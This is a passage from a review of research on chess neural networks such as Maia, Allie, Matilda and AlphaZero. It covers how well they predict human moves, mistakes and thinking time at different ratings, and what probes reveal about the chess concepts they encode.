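| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| 2800 and above | 48.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

The larger version of Maia-3 is barely more accurate than the smaller one for the weakest players, but 2.4 percentage points more accurate for those rated 2500 to 2800. Monroe and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own tests and attribute it to two sources of error. Weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so much of the error comes from the players and no network can remove it. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn, so a better network has more room to improve. Monroe and colleagues think accuracy for weak and middling players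 levels off at around 50 per cent, although information such as the player's identity could still raise it.

Strong players often agree on the best move, so any system that finds good moves will match them fairly often. Greater accuracy for strong players therefore doesn't mean that a network's processing is more like their thinking. In the strongest of the three groups that Tang and colleagues tested, the best Leela version matched 48.7 per cent of moves and Maia-2 matched 53.9 per cent. In the weakest group, the figures were 40.5 and 51.7 per cent. Training on human games gave Maia-2 an advantage of about 11 percentage points in the weakest group but only about 5 in the strongest.

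Accuracy drops again above a rating of 2800. Maia-2 puts everyone rated above 2000 in a single category, so a good club player and a grandmaster count as the same skill level. Maia-3 receives the exact rating, but its training gave all players above 2600 together no more weight than one ordinary 100-point band. Most of the available training games are online games between amateurs, largely blitz, and very few involve grandmasters.

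Computers are another problem at the top Lichess ratings. Carlson found that declared engines and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, mainly by cheating, supplied 59 to 77 per cent of the data between 2900 and 3000, and 76 to 98 per cent above 3000. A model tested on unfiltered games at that level would mostly be predicting engines' moves. Carlson removed these accounts from the data.

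A player rated 2800 on Lichess isn't necessarily a grandmaster, and online games differ from tournament games. Siu and Istead tested models on 25,000 positions from over-the-board games played between 2020 and 2024 by players of various strengths. Maia-2 matched 49.6 per cent of the players' moves and Allie matched 55.7 per cent. Their own model, UniMaia, matched 61.6 per cent, but it received a written description of each game that could name the opening, and the test included opening moves.

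The most direct evidence about grandmasters comes from *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026), which uses the games of sixteen leading players, including Capablanca, Fischer, Karpov and Kasparov. Maia-2 correctly predicted 45.0 per cent of their moves on average, ranging from 43.3 per cent for Petrosian to 48.6 per cent for Capablanca. This is well below its accuracy for strong players online. Longer thinking times, openings from another era or the players' strength could explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

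### Predicting one particular player

Sogliuzzo and colleagues then adapted Maia-2 to each of the sixteen players by replacing the numbers that represent a rating above 2000 with numbers fitted to that player's games, leaving the network unchanged. Average accuracy rose only to 45.5 per cent. Either these players share most of their habits, or a few numbers can't capture their differences.

Adding 100 simulations of tree search lowered accuracy to 26.3 per cent. The size of this drop is hard to reconcile with the results of Jacob and colleagues, whose least successful setting lowered the 1900 network's accuracy by less than one point. The size probably reflects how this search was set up.

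Yet by another measure, search made the model's moves more like the players'. Sogliuzzo and colleagues compressed each move, together with the positions before and after it, into a point on a map of 225 cells, and compared the distribution of a player's moves over the cells with the model's. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the gap shrank from 0.141 to 0.101 with search. Two samples of the same player's games differed by 0.046. They conclude that accuracy doesn't capture all of a player's style, but acknowledge that search may simply have spread the model's moves more evenly over the map. Because the model still gets nearly three-quarters of a player's moves wrong, the evidence that it has captured that player is weak.

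Researchers have had more success with players who have more recorded games. According to Carlson, McIlroy-Young and colleagues retrained Maia on individual players in 2022 and gained 4 to 5 percentage points in accuracy, but they needed at least 5,000 games from each player. Carlson's own model represents a player's style with 32 numbers. For players rated above 2500, adding these numbers reduced the loss by 0.4 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged. The benefit was concentrated in the first ten plies, so much of this "style" may be a player's choice of openings.

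Grandmasters disagree about whether style exists. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), some, including Anatoly Karpov, have denied having a style and said that they only looked for the best move. If they are right, a model that predicts a grandmaster's moves would gain more from evaluating moves more accurately than from learning the player's habits.

### Adding search for the strongest players

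Carlson took this approach with Matilda, which combines Maia-3 with a conventional engine. The inspiration was Mikhail Botvinnik, a world champion who wanted programs to imitate the way grandmasters think. Matilda works in three steps:

1. Maia-3 gives every legal move a probability, and the 16 most probable become candidates. Even for players rated above 3000, they include the move played in 99.7 per cent of positions.
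2. Stockfish searches the candidates and scores each one.
3. A small network compares the candidates and adjusts Maia-3's probabilities, using Stockfish's scores and information about the position.

The small network starts with all its adjustments at zero, so before training, Matilda makes exactly the same predictions as Maia-3. If the other moves are not adjusted, an adjustment of +1 multiplies a move's odds by e, or about 2.7, which raises a probability of 30 per cent to 54 per cent.

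For players rated 2500 to 2800, Matilda was hardly more accurate than Maia-3. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, Matilda raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. Only 105 players were in this group, even with rapid games included, but Matilda improved predictions for 91 per cent of them.

Stockfish's scores account for most of the improvement. Carlson trained smaller versions on the same games, with and without the scores. Without them, the loss was only about half a per cent lower than Maia-3's. Adding the scores reduced the loss by a further 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6 per cent above 3000. Scores from Leela worked about as well as Stockfish's, except above 3000.

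Adding Stockfish's scores improved the predictions most, by 41 per cent, in positions where Maia-3's top prediction was at least a pawn worse than the best candidate and the human played Stockfish's first choice. When the human chose another move, the scores made the predictions slightly worse. Carlson takes this as a sign of human calculation. On this view, Maia-3 supplies the moves that come to mind, and Stockfish stands in for the checking that rules some of them out, much as in de Groot's account of how players work through their candidates.

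Stockfish's scores give Matilda information about which moves are good, but not about how people find them. A grandmaster may calculate and then reject the move Maia-3 rates most likely, or may recognise at once that it fails, using patterns Maia-3 never learned because it trained on few elite games. Training Matilda without the scores does little to rule out the second possibility, because Carlson left Maia-3 unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it, which may not have been able to learn many new patterns. Searchless versions of Leela find many strong moves in a single pass, so a better test would replace Stockfish's scores with their move probabilities. If these improved the predictions just as much, the gain would not be evidence of calculation.

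Carlson also repeated the experiment in Go to consider whether elite players had simply memorised engine moves. Search scores made almost no difference to predictions for amateurs but reduced the loss by 1.8 per cent for professional games from 2014 and 2015, and by 2.2 per cent for games from 2025. Professionals in the earlier games had no superhuman Go programs to study with, so memorised engine moves can't explain the reduction for those games, though better pattern recognition still could.

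## Human mistakes, skill levels and thinking time in move-prediction networks

The best move-prediction networks correctly predict more than half of human moves, but many of those are good moves that an engine would also find. Mistakes are a better test of whether a network plays like a person, because a position usually offers many ways to go wrong and people tend to choose some of them more than others. People also play differently depending on their skill and remaining time. A network that reproduced all these patterns would resemble human players more closely than its accuracy alone could show, although it could still choose its moves by a different process.

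### Human biases in Maia's moves

In their book *Invisible Chess Moves*, Yochanan Afek and Emmanuel Neiman described several kinds of good move that players tend to overlook. Players notice advances more readily than retreats, and moves in the centre more than moves near the edge. They follow rules from chess lessons, such as castling and bringing out the pieces, and see captures and checks before quieter moves.

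In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) looked for these biases in the 1900 version of Maia. They were mainly studying human-machine teams and used Maia in place of the human, so they wanted to check that it was a reasonable substitute. They paired Maia with a Leela network, both without search, in games against Stockfish. When the two networks disagreed, the program picked one of their moves at random.

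In 10,000 such disagreements, Maia was more likely than Leela to capture, give check, castle or move a knight, bishop or queen. It was less likely to make a flank move, one that starts and ends within the three files on either side of the board. These differences all match the human biases, but Maia was no less likely than Leela to move backwards.

The result for backward moves is hard to interpret because the comparison was with Leela, not with people. Maia may lack the human bias, or Leela may avoid retreats just as often. Maia's apparently high rate of captures could likewise mean that Leela makes unusually few. A better test would use positions where the best move is a retreat, and others where an equally good move goes forward. If players rated 1900 missed 60 per cent of the retreats and 40 per cent of the advances, Maia should show a similar gap if it shares their bias.

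Individual mistakes are harder to predict than good moves. Tang and colleagues found that both Maia-2 and the original Maia generally became less accurate as the human's move got worse, though Maia-2 was more accurate than Maia over most of the range. Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders and considers all earlier models of human chess to have the same limitation.

Part of the problem is that programs often use only a network's top choice. Suppose 40 of 100 players find the right move in a position, while the other 60 make six different mistakes, ten players each. A network that predicts these proportions correctly will rank the right move first. Always choosing that move matches 40 per cent of the players, the highest accuracy possible, but it means the program never makes a mistake where most people do. If the program instead samples, picking moves at random according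 to the network's probabilities, it will go wrong 60 per cent of the time, like the players. The same network can therefore play much too well or at about the right level, depending on how the program uses its output.

### Weaker play with the same knowledge

Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as input, so researchers can make the network play worse by lowering the rating, without changing the position or the weights. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked whether the network has less chess knowledge available at a low rating or uses the same knowledge differently.

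Researchers collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, switches to the best move at some higher rating and plays it at every rating above that. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They then fitted linear probes for 172 concepts that a program can compute directly from the board, such as whether the piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders, or whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once.

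The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and their accuracy hardly changed across the 11 rating levels. Probes fitted at the highest level were still about 93 per cent accurate on activations from the lowest. So when Maia-2 plays like a beginner and leaves a knight to be captured, its activations still encode the threat to the knight.

The network's design makes this less surprising. Its first part processes the board without the ratings. The ratings enter only in the two transformer blocks that follow, where they change how the network combines the features it has already extracted.

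A successful probe doesn't show that a network uses the information, so Jiao and colleagues also tried to recover the strong moves. In one experiment, they retrained only the final layer, which converts 1,024 activations into a score for each move. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts, using the best moves as targets. In another, they kept the weights fixed and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concept. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move in positions it had not seen during these experiments.

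| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Features amplified | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features raised the lowest figure only to 16.3 per cent. The researchers also trained the final layers solely on activations from the highest rating. When used at the lowest rating, these layers still found the best move 80.0 per cent of the time, so the activations at the two ratings must be similar enough for the same layers to work on both.

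### Does the network hide the strong move?

These results could suggest that Maia-2 finds the strong move at every rating and suppresses it when the rating is low. A real beginner can't do that, because they haven't learned to spot tactics such as forks.

But the retrained layers may have supplied part of the answer. Each one learned from positions that shared a concept and whose best move dealt with that concept. If the concept is a threat to the piece on f3, the layer can learn to move or defend that piece. The retrained layers did worse on average than the unchanged network on positions involving other concepts, at every rating band except the lowest. The experiment resembles telling beginners that the knight on f3 is in danger. Many would then find a good reply, because they already knew how the pieces capture and just hadn't noticed the threat.

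Beginners also fail to use some of what they know, so Maia-2 may be more like them than it first appears. But beginners lack some of the knowledge entirely, while Maia-2 encodes all the measured concepts almost equally well at every rating. Jiao and colleagues warn that a simulated student who makes a beginner's mistakes may not have a beginner's knowledge. They add that their concepts describe only the current board, so the probes could have missed differences in planning. They also don't claim to have found the only way in which the rating changes Maia-2's play.

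Leela's forgotten puzzles, in which an earlier layer ranks the winning move first but the final output doesn't, are better evidence of a suppressed solution. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. But Leela learned from self-play and has no skill setting, so it wasn't imitating a weaker player. To show the same thing in Maia-2, researchers would need to find that, with the rating set low, the strong move ranks first at an intermediate stage and then drops below another move.

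### Stronger settings, deeper layers

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined how the rating affects processing inside Maia-3. The version with 23 million parameters has eight layers of 16 attention heads each. Litman switched off the heads one at a time, measured how much the score of a chosen move changed, and calculated the average depth at which heads influenced it:

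depth = Σ(layer × effect) / Σ(effect)

If heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1, the depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the total effect of layer 6 rises to 3, the depth becomes (2 × 3 + 6 × 3) / 6 = 4.

The moves were forks that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at each of the 18 steps. It also rose by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for quiet moves and blunders, although the blunders became less probable at higher ratings. The increase therefore doesn't come only from the network becoming more confident in a good move.

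In Maia-3, one head in an early layer had about the same effect on forks at every rating. Two later heads had four to eight times as much effect on knight forks at 2500 as at 700. At 2500, they accounted for 30 per cent of the total. One of them mostly connects squares a knight's move apart, and often links a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could fork it. At low ratings, Maia-3 seems to rely on a general-purpose early step and make little use of the specialised later heads.

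That is closer to how one might imagine a beginner than to a network that detects the fork and then suppresses it. Suppression is still possible, though, because Litman measured each head's effect on the move's score, and a head could detect the fork at a low rating while later layers don't use the result. The main measurements also came from positions where Maia-3 preferred the fork at every rating, unlike the positions that Jiao and colleagues chose for their blunders.

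Litman sees a parallel with van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But a network layer doesn't correspond to a move, and if deeper processing meant looking further ahead, the shift should be larger for longer checkmates. The extra shift relative to the best other move in the same position was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three, with overlapping margins of error. For knight forks, more than half of the shift occurred between ratings of 700 and 1100, and only about a tenth between 2000 and 2500, so the result is more informative about how the network separates beginners from club players than about grandmasters.

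Suppression in Maia-3 can also improve its play. In an earlier post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), Litman studied a single attention head in the smallest version of Maia-3. The head first looked like a detector of knight forks. Further tests showed that it also lowers the scores of bad knight moves, about three times as strongly for quiet, aimless moves as for those that attack something. Litman compares this to the way de Groot's masters avoided wasting time on bad moves. The comparison would be stronger if the head did less at low ratings, but the experiment used only a high rating.

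### Predicting how long people think

People also differ from most chess networks in how they use time. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a model with separate outputs that predict a player's next move, the thinking time in seconds and the likely result of the game. Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. Its training started from the weights of the language model GPT-2 and used 91 million Lichess blitz games.

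Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with people's actual times and accounted for about half of the variance. The predictions were usually too short when people thought for a long time, probably because most blitz moves take less than five seconds. Allie also predicts resignation, which it treats as another possible move. It resigned in 86.4 per cent of the positions where the human did, and in 0.1 per cent of those where the human played on.

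Zhang and colleagues then used the predicted time to decide how much Monte Carlo tree search to add:

number of simulations = c × predicted thinking time

rounded down to a whole number. With c = 10, Allie would run 10 simulations where it expects a person to think for one second and 200 where it expects 20 seconds. The researchers set c so that the average was 50 per move, and compared this version with one that always ran 50.

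The programs played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Each program was supposed to play at its opponent's level. The researchers sorted opponents into 200-point rating bands and measured the gap between each program's performance and the band's average rating.

| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against players rated 1100 | Performance against players rated 2500 |
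|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 simulations per move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search based on predicted time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Search helped Allie most against strong players, and varying the length of the search helped even with the same total computation. One likely reason is that people think longest where calculation is most useful, as Russek and colleagues found, so Allie could learn from human games where to search longer.

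The version of Allie that varied its search was better at matching an opponent's strength but no better at predicting moves, so the results don't show that varying the search made its choices more human. Zhang and colleagues call a rating of 2500 grandmaster level, but the ratings in the study were Lichess blitz ratings, not FIDE ones.

Many players liked Allie, but some complained that it blundered late in games and sometimes took too long to move when only one move made sense. The players knew they were playing a program, which may have affected their opinions. On recorded games, though, Allie's move predictions became more accurate towards the end.

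### Giving the network a clock

Allie predicts how long a person will think without knowing how much time the person has left. The original Maia and Maia-3 avoid the problem by leaving out positions in which players are short of time. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, included these positions and gave time information to a network with the same basic design as Maia-3. They added four tokens to the 64 for the squares, covering the time control, each player's remaining time and the pace of the last eight moves. They trained a second network in the same way but with the time information blanked out.

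The network with clock information matched 56.2 per cent of human moves in games from May 2026, compared with 55.5 per cent for the one without it, a gain of 0.73 percentage points. When players had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left, which is under nine seconds in a three-minute game, the gain was 2.45 points. The gain was also larger for stronger players, perhaps because they respond to the clock more consistently.

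Both networks predicted moves more accurately when players were in severe time trouble than when they had plenty of time, even though the players' moves were much worse. The type of position probably explains this, since time trouble comes late in the game and Otter's accuracy rises from 52 per cent in the opening to 62 per cent in the endgame. Otter takes the clock as input, which added 2.38 points to its overall accuracy. It isn't clear why the clock helped Otter so much more than the other network, because the two studies used different designs and Otter's covered only rapid games.

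Dziwniel and Lu then compared the quality of the moves, sampling from each network's probabilities so that it could make mistakes as often as people do. People lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had plenty of time and 136 in severe time trouble. The network without clock information played slightly worse than people who had plenty of time and 14.9 centipawns per move better than people in severe time trouble, as one would expect if it had learned an average of hurried and unhurried play. The network with clock information differed from people in severe time trouble by only 1.4 centipawns per move, which was within the margin of error.

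The most convincing test used 183,426 positions in which the human had been in time trouble. When it was severe, people blundered on 11.6 per cent of their moves. The network with the clock blundered on 11.4 per cent, and the network without it on 9.5 per cent. Dziwniel and Lu then gave the network with the clock the same positions, but with false information that the players had plenty of time, and its blunder rate fell to 9.0 per cent. Since the positions and the weights were the same, the change in time information must have caused the drop.

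The clock also helped the network predict thinking time. In severe time trouble, people took 1.2 seconds per move on average. The network with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one without it predicted 3.1. The network also predicted a separate time for each possible move, so in the same position it could predict a short time for a forced recapture and a long one for a sacrifice. When the predictions didn't depend on the move, the average error rose from 2.33 to 3.75 seconds.

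A larger version of the network, with 79 million parameters, was 4.92 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3 in severe time trouble. Shuffling the clock information between positions removed 4.3 of those points. On the kind of positions Maia-3 was trained for, those from blitz games before either player drops below 30 seconds, the advantage was only 0.42 points. Dziwniel and Lu haven't tested whether people find their network more human to play against. The results on blunders come from a single training run of each network.

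### Imitating thought of any length

A network can blunder more when its clock runs low without having had less time to think. Suppose that 60 per cent of players find the Greek gift sacrifice when they have five minutes to consider it, and 20 per cent when they have five seconds. A network can learn to reproduce both percentages exactly, with only the time information in its input changing. The players with five seconds miss the sacrifice because they can't finish calculating, whereas the network gives it a lower probability because people in a hurry usually played something else. Similarly, Allie takes a single forward pass to predict that a person will think for 20 seconds.

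Researchers can get closer to the human process by letting the amount of computation vary. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) treats a player's choices as the output of an algorithm that can stop at any point, and estimates how long it ran. In chess and two other tasks, this approach could predict choices better than standard models of limited rationality, though a good fit doesn't prove that people use the same algorithm. Allie's search also varies in length, but Allie sets the number of simulations before the search begins. A human player can extend the search partway through, for example by spending another ten minutes on a Greek gift sacrifice after discovering an unexpected defence.

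## Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Maia and Allie learned from games between people, so any human idea inside them could have been copied from those games. AlphaZero learned only from its own games, and nothing in its training rewarded it for playing like a person. If its network encodes something like king safety, the idea must have come from chess itself. That makes AlphaZero a better test of whether networks and people represent positions alike.

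In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in the network. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind or Google, and one was Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. They found many such concepts, but how much this means depends on what counts as having a concept.

### Three grades of having a concept

At the lowest grade, researchers can read the concept out of the network's activations. In the Greek gift position, a linear probe might correctly classify Black's king as in danger. This result is modest because anything a program can compute from the board is already present in the input. A successful probe on a later layer shows that a simple weighted sum of that layer's activations can recover the information.

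At the next grade, the network uses the information, so if researchers altered the activations to encode a safe king, its evaluation or choice of move would change. Maia-2 seems to fall short of this grade when, playing at a low rating, it encodes the threat to a knight but lets the knight be captured.

At the highest grade, the network applies the concept as a person would. A grandmaster who sees that a king is unsafe may bring pieces back to defend it, keep the position closed or give up a pawn to exchange queens. A network that only lowered its estimate of the result would use the information much more narrowly.

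Philosophers have made similar distinctions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that part of a language network represents a property. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases them, the activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. A player who wrongly believes a king is safe will make mistakes as a result. Lin and colleagues caused a similar error in a Leela network. When they made its activations encode a defender that wasn't there, the probability it assigned to an immediate checkmate fell.

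*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion and argues that tying a representation to one task makes the claim less general. None of Harding's criteria requires a network to apply a concept as people do, so a network could meet all three and still not reach the highest grade.

### Fitting the probes

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. For the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts, including material, mobility, king safety, threats and space, from the handwritten evaluation formula of Stockfish 8. They chose this old version so that readers could compare the results with *Game Changer*, a book on AlphaZero's style by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. They also wrote 116 concepts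 of their own, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen or has a pawn pinned to the king.

The researchers trained AlphaZero again from random weights for a million steps and examined versions of the network from different points in training. The network has 20 blocks of layers, each of which adds its result to the activations it receives. For every concept, block and version, the researchers fitted a separate probe:

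g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations after the block, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The fitting procedure chooses w and b to make the following quantity as small as possible over the training positions:

(g(z) − c)² + λ|w|

The first term is the squared difference between the probe's output and the true value of the concept, c. The second penalises large weights in the probe and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe uses relatively few activations. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also converts its output into a probability. The network's weights stay fixed.

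The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase database. McGrath and colleagues trained most probes on 100,000 positions and tested all of them on positions left out of the training. For concepts with a range of values, the score was r², the share of the variance that the probe accounts for. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and being right 90 per cent of the time scored 0.8.

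They also fitted probes to the raw input, because some concepts are easy to read from the board without any network. Counting pieces takes only a weighted sum over the squares. Detecting a check takes more, since a rook on e1 attacks a king on e8 only if all the squares between them are empty, and a weighted sum can't express that condition. If a probe does much better after ten blocks than on the input, the network has done some of the computation needed to detect the concept. They also fitted probes to the untrained network for comparison, and probes fitted to random labels scored zero everywhere.

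### One concept from start to finish

McGrath and colleagues plotted the score for each concept against training time and network depth in what they call "what–when–where" plots. One plot covers Stockfish 8's total score, the engine's overall evaluation of a position, measured in pawns. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports an r² above 0.75 for this concept after ten blocks in networks trained for 64,000 steps or more.

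An r² of 0.75 is good but far from exact. If the scores in the test positions had a standard deviation of two pawns, the typical error would be

2 × √(1 − 0.75) = 1 pawn

That would usually be enough to distinguish a winning position from a level one, but not to choose between two reasonable moves.

Many of the other plots have a similar shape. Scores are low on the input and in the untrained network, and they stay low until about 32,000 steps, or 3 per cent of the training. After that point in training, scores rise quickly over the network's first blocks and level off, typically by the tenth. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either select a move or compute something that the tested concepts don't cover.

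Some concepts did not follow this pattern. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept improving through the whole network. Detecting that threat requires looking one move ahead, so the result fits the evidence of look-ahead in Leela. The match with Stockfish's "threats" score improved at first, then got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the later blocks after about 100,000 training steps. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that human concepts also faded in the later layers of another chess network.

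McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for the total score was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe's prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to allow for this, because Stockfish's search plays out the exchange before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. If this explanation is right, some of the probe's largest errors come from positions where AlphaZero's network accounts for a capture that is missing from the Stockfish score used as the label.

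### Material before king safety

The probes show when a concept becomes readable, but not how much it matters to AlphaZero's evaluation. To estimate that, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's value output from the concepts alone:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, the same range as the value output. A large weight means the evaluation changes a lot when the concept does.

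They first used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights converged towards the values that beginners learn, which Doggers, in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, gives as nine pawns for a queen, five for a rook and three for a bishop or knight. They then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Together, the two analyses and the opening moves suggest this order of learning:

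| Training steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space first have a measurable weight |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility first have one |
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learns most of the importance of material |
| 25,000–60,000 | It comes to prefer standard opening moves |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility gain much more weight |
| After 128,000 | Piece values are close to the textbook ones |

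Later in training, AlphaZero gave less weight to material and more to king safety and mobility. ChessBase calls this surprisingly human-like, because beginners also count pieces before they learn to judge the rest of a position.

The sixth concept, imbalance, received a small weight at 32,000 steps, but this soon fell back to about zero. Probes could detect imbalance in the early blocks but not in the last one. The network therefore had this concept at the lowest grade, and its evaluation seems not to have used it directly.

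Kramnik reached a similar account of AlphaZero's progress before seeing the other results. The researchers took versions from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps and had each consecutive pair play 100 games. The 32,000-step version won every game against the 16,000-step version, which Kramnik thought had only a crude understanding of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. The 64,000-step version won 79 games, drew 20 and lost one against its predecessor. Kramnik put this down mainly to king safety, since the weaker version overestimated its own attacks and underestimated its opponent's. The 128,000-step version was better still at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well and won with the extra material.

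Kramnik's reading of the games is that of one grandmaster, who is also a co-author. Still, it supports the probe results because it rests on different evidence. It is also some evidence that AlphaZero uses king safety when it plays, since a player that judges attacks correctly must be responding to something related to king safety. It doesn't establish whether this is the same quantity the probes measured.

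Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. The researchers tested this using games from sharp and quieter openings, but Doggers reports that they considered the evidence only circumstantial.

### Five centuries of openings

For the first 25,000 steps, AlphaZero's policy gave all opening moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted the standard ones quickly. The move 1.e4 became established within about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the training. After 1.e4 e5, the network took up both 2.d4 and 2.Nf3, then dropped 2.d4 almost as quickly. Black's four most respectable replies to 1.e4 (pawn moves to c5, c6, e5 and e6) together began with 20 per cent of the probability, because they are four of 20 possible moves, and had 80 per cent by 60,000 steps.

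This burst came just after the network learned the importance of material and while mobility was gaining weight in its evaluations. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero needed these concepts to recognise good openings. That is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't establish it. The network was improving in many ways at once, and better play overall would have produced better data for learning both the concepts and the openings.

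Human opening history ran in the other direction. McGrath and colleagues compared the two with entropy, a measure of how widely choices are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each first move. If all 20 legal first moves are equally likely, H is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. If everyone plays the same move, it is 0.

| | Earliest entropy | Latest entropy | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
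|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 4.32 bits | 2.86 bits | from 20 to about 7 |
| Recorded human games | 0.33 bits | 1.87 bits | from about 1.3 to 3.7 |

In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, players nearly always began with 1.e4. Over the next two centuries, 1.d4, 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 became respectable alternatives. AlphaZero started by trying every first move and discarded the ones that didn't work, yet it ended with a wider spread than top human players had at the end of the twentieth century.

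McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The databases mostly contain games by relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's history includes its games as a beginner. The human data also describe a community whose members study one another's games, whereas each AlphaZero run has a single evolving strategy. The preprint's data include only 135 games from before 1800. One person's games from the first day of learning onward would be a better comparison, but no database contains enough such games.

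AlphaZero can develop different opening preferences in different training runs. In the Ruy Lopez (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5), Black's two main replies are 3...a6 and 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence. Players long considered the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik used it successfully against Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. Many now regard the two moves as equally good. In four separate training runs, AlphaZero's policy gave the Berlin probabilities of 92.8, 88.9, 7.7 and 5.5 per cent. In the two runs where the Berlin's probability was low, 3...a6 received more than 85 per cent.

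Nenad Tomašev, another co-author, told Doggers he had wondered whether chess theory would develop the same way if history started again. Researchers can explore a similar question by retraining AlphaZero, and the results partly agree from run to run. The basic concepts seem more stable than the choice between two equally good openings.

### Present but possibly unused

Most of this evidence is correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. Neuroscientists face the same problem, and *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information in one brain area may not count as a representation if it never reaches the rest of the system.

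Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrated the problem in a transformer that counts black shapes in an image. The transformer has separate activations for each patch of the image. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with more than 90 per cent accuracy from the patches that contained shapes. But when the researchers replaced those activations with ones from an image with a different count, the network's answer didn't change. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, yet replacing the activations there could change the answer from one to two. The places where a probe reads a concept most accurately may therefore not be the places where the network uses it.

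A method called amnesic probing tests use more directly. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the steps, which would work as follows for king safety:

1. Check that a probe can read king safety from the activations.
2. Remove that information and see whether the network's moves or evaluations get worse.
3. Remove the same amount of random information and check that this does less damage.
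4. Put the information about king safety back and check that the network recovers.

McGrath and colleagues didn't do this with AlphaZero, but there is evidence about use from related networks. Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly Leela's policy favoured some of the same Stockfish 8 concepts:

preference = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

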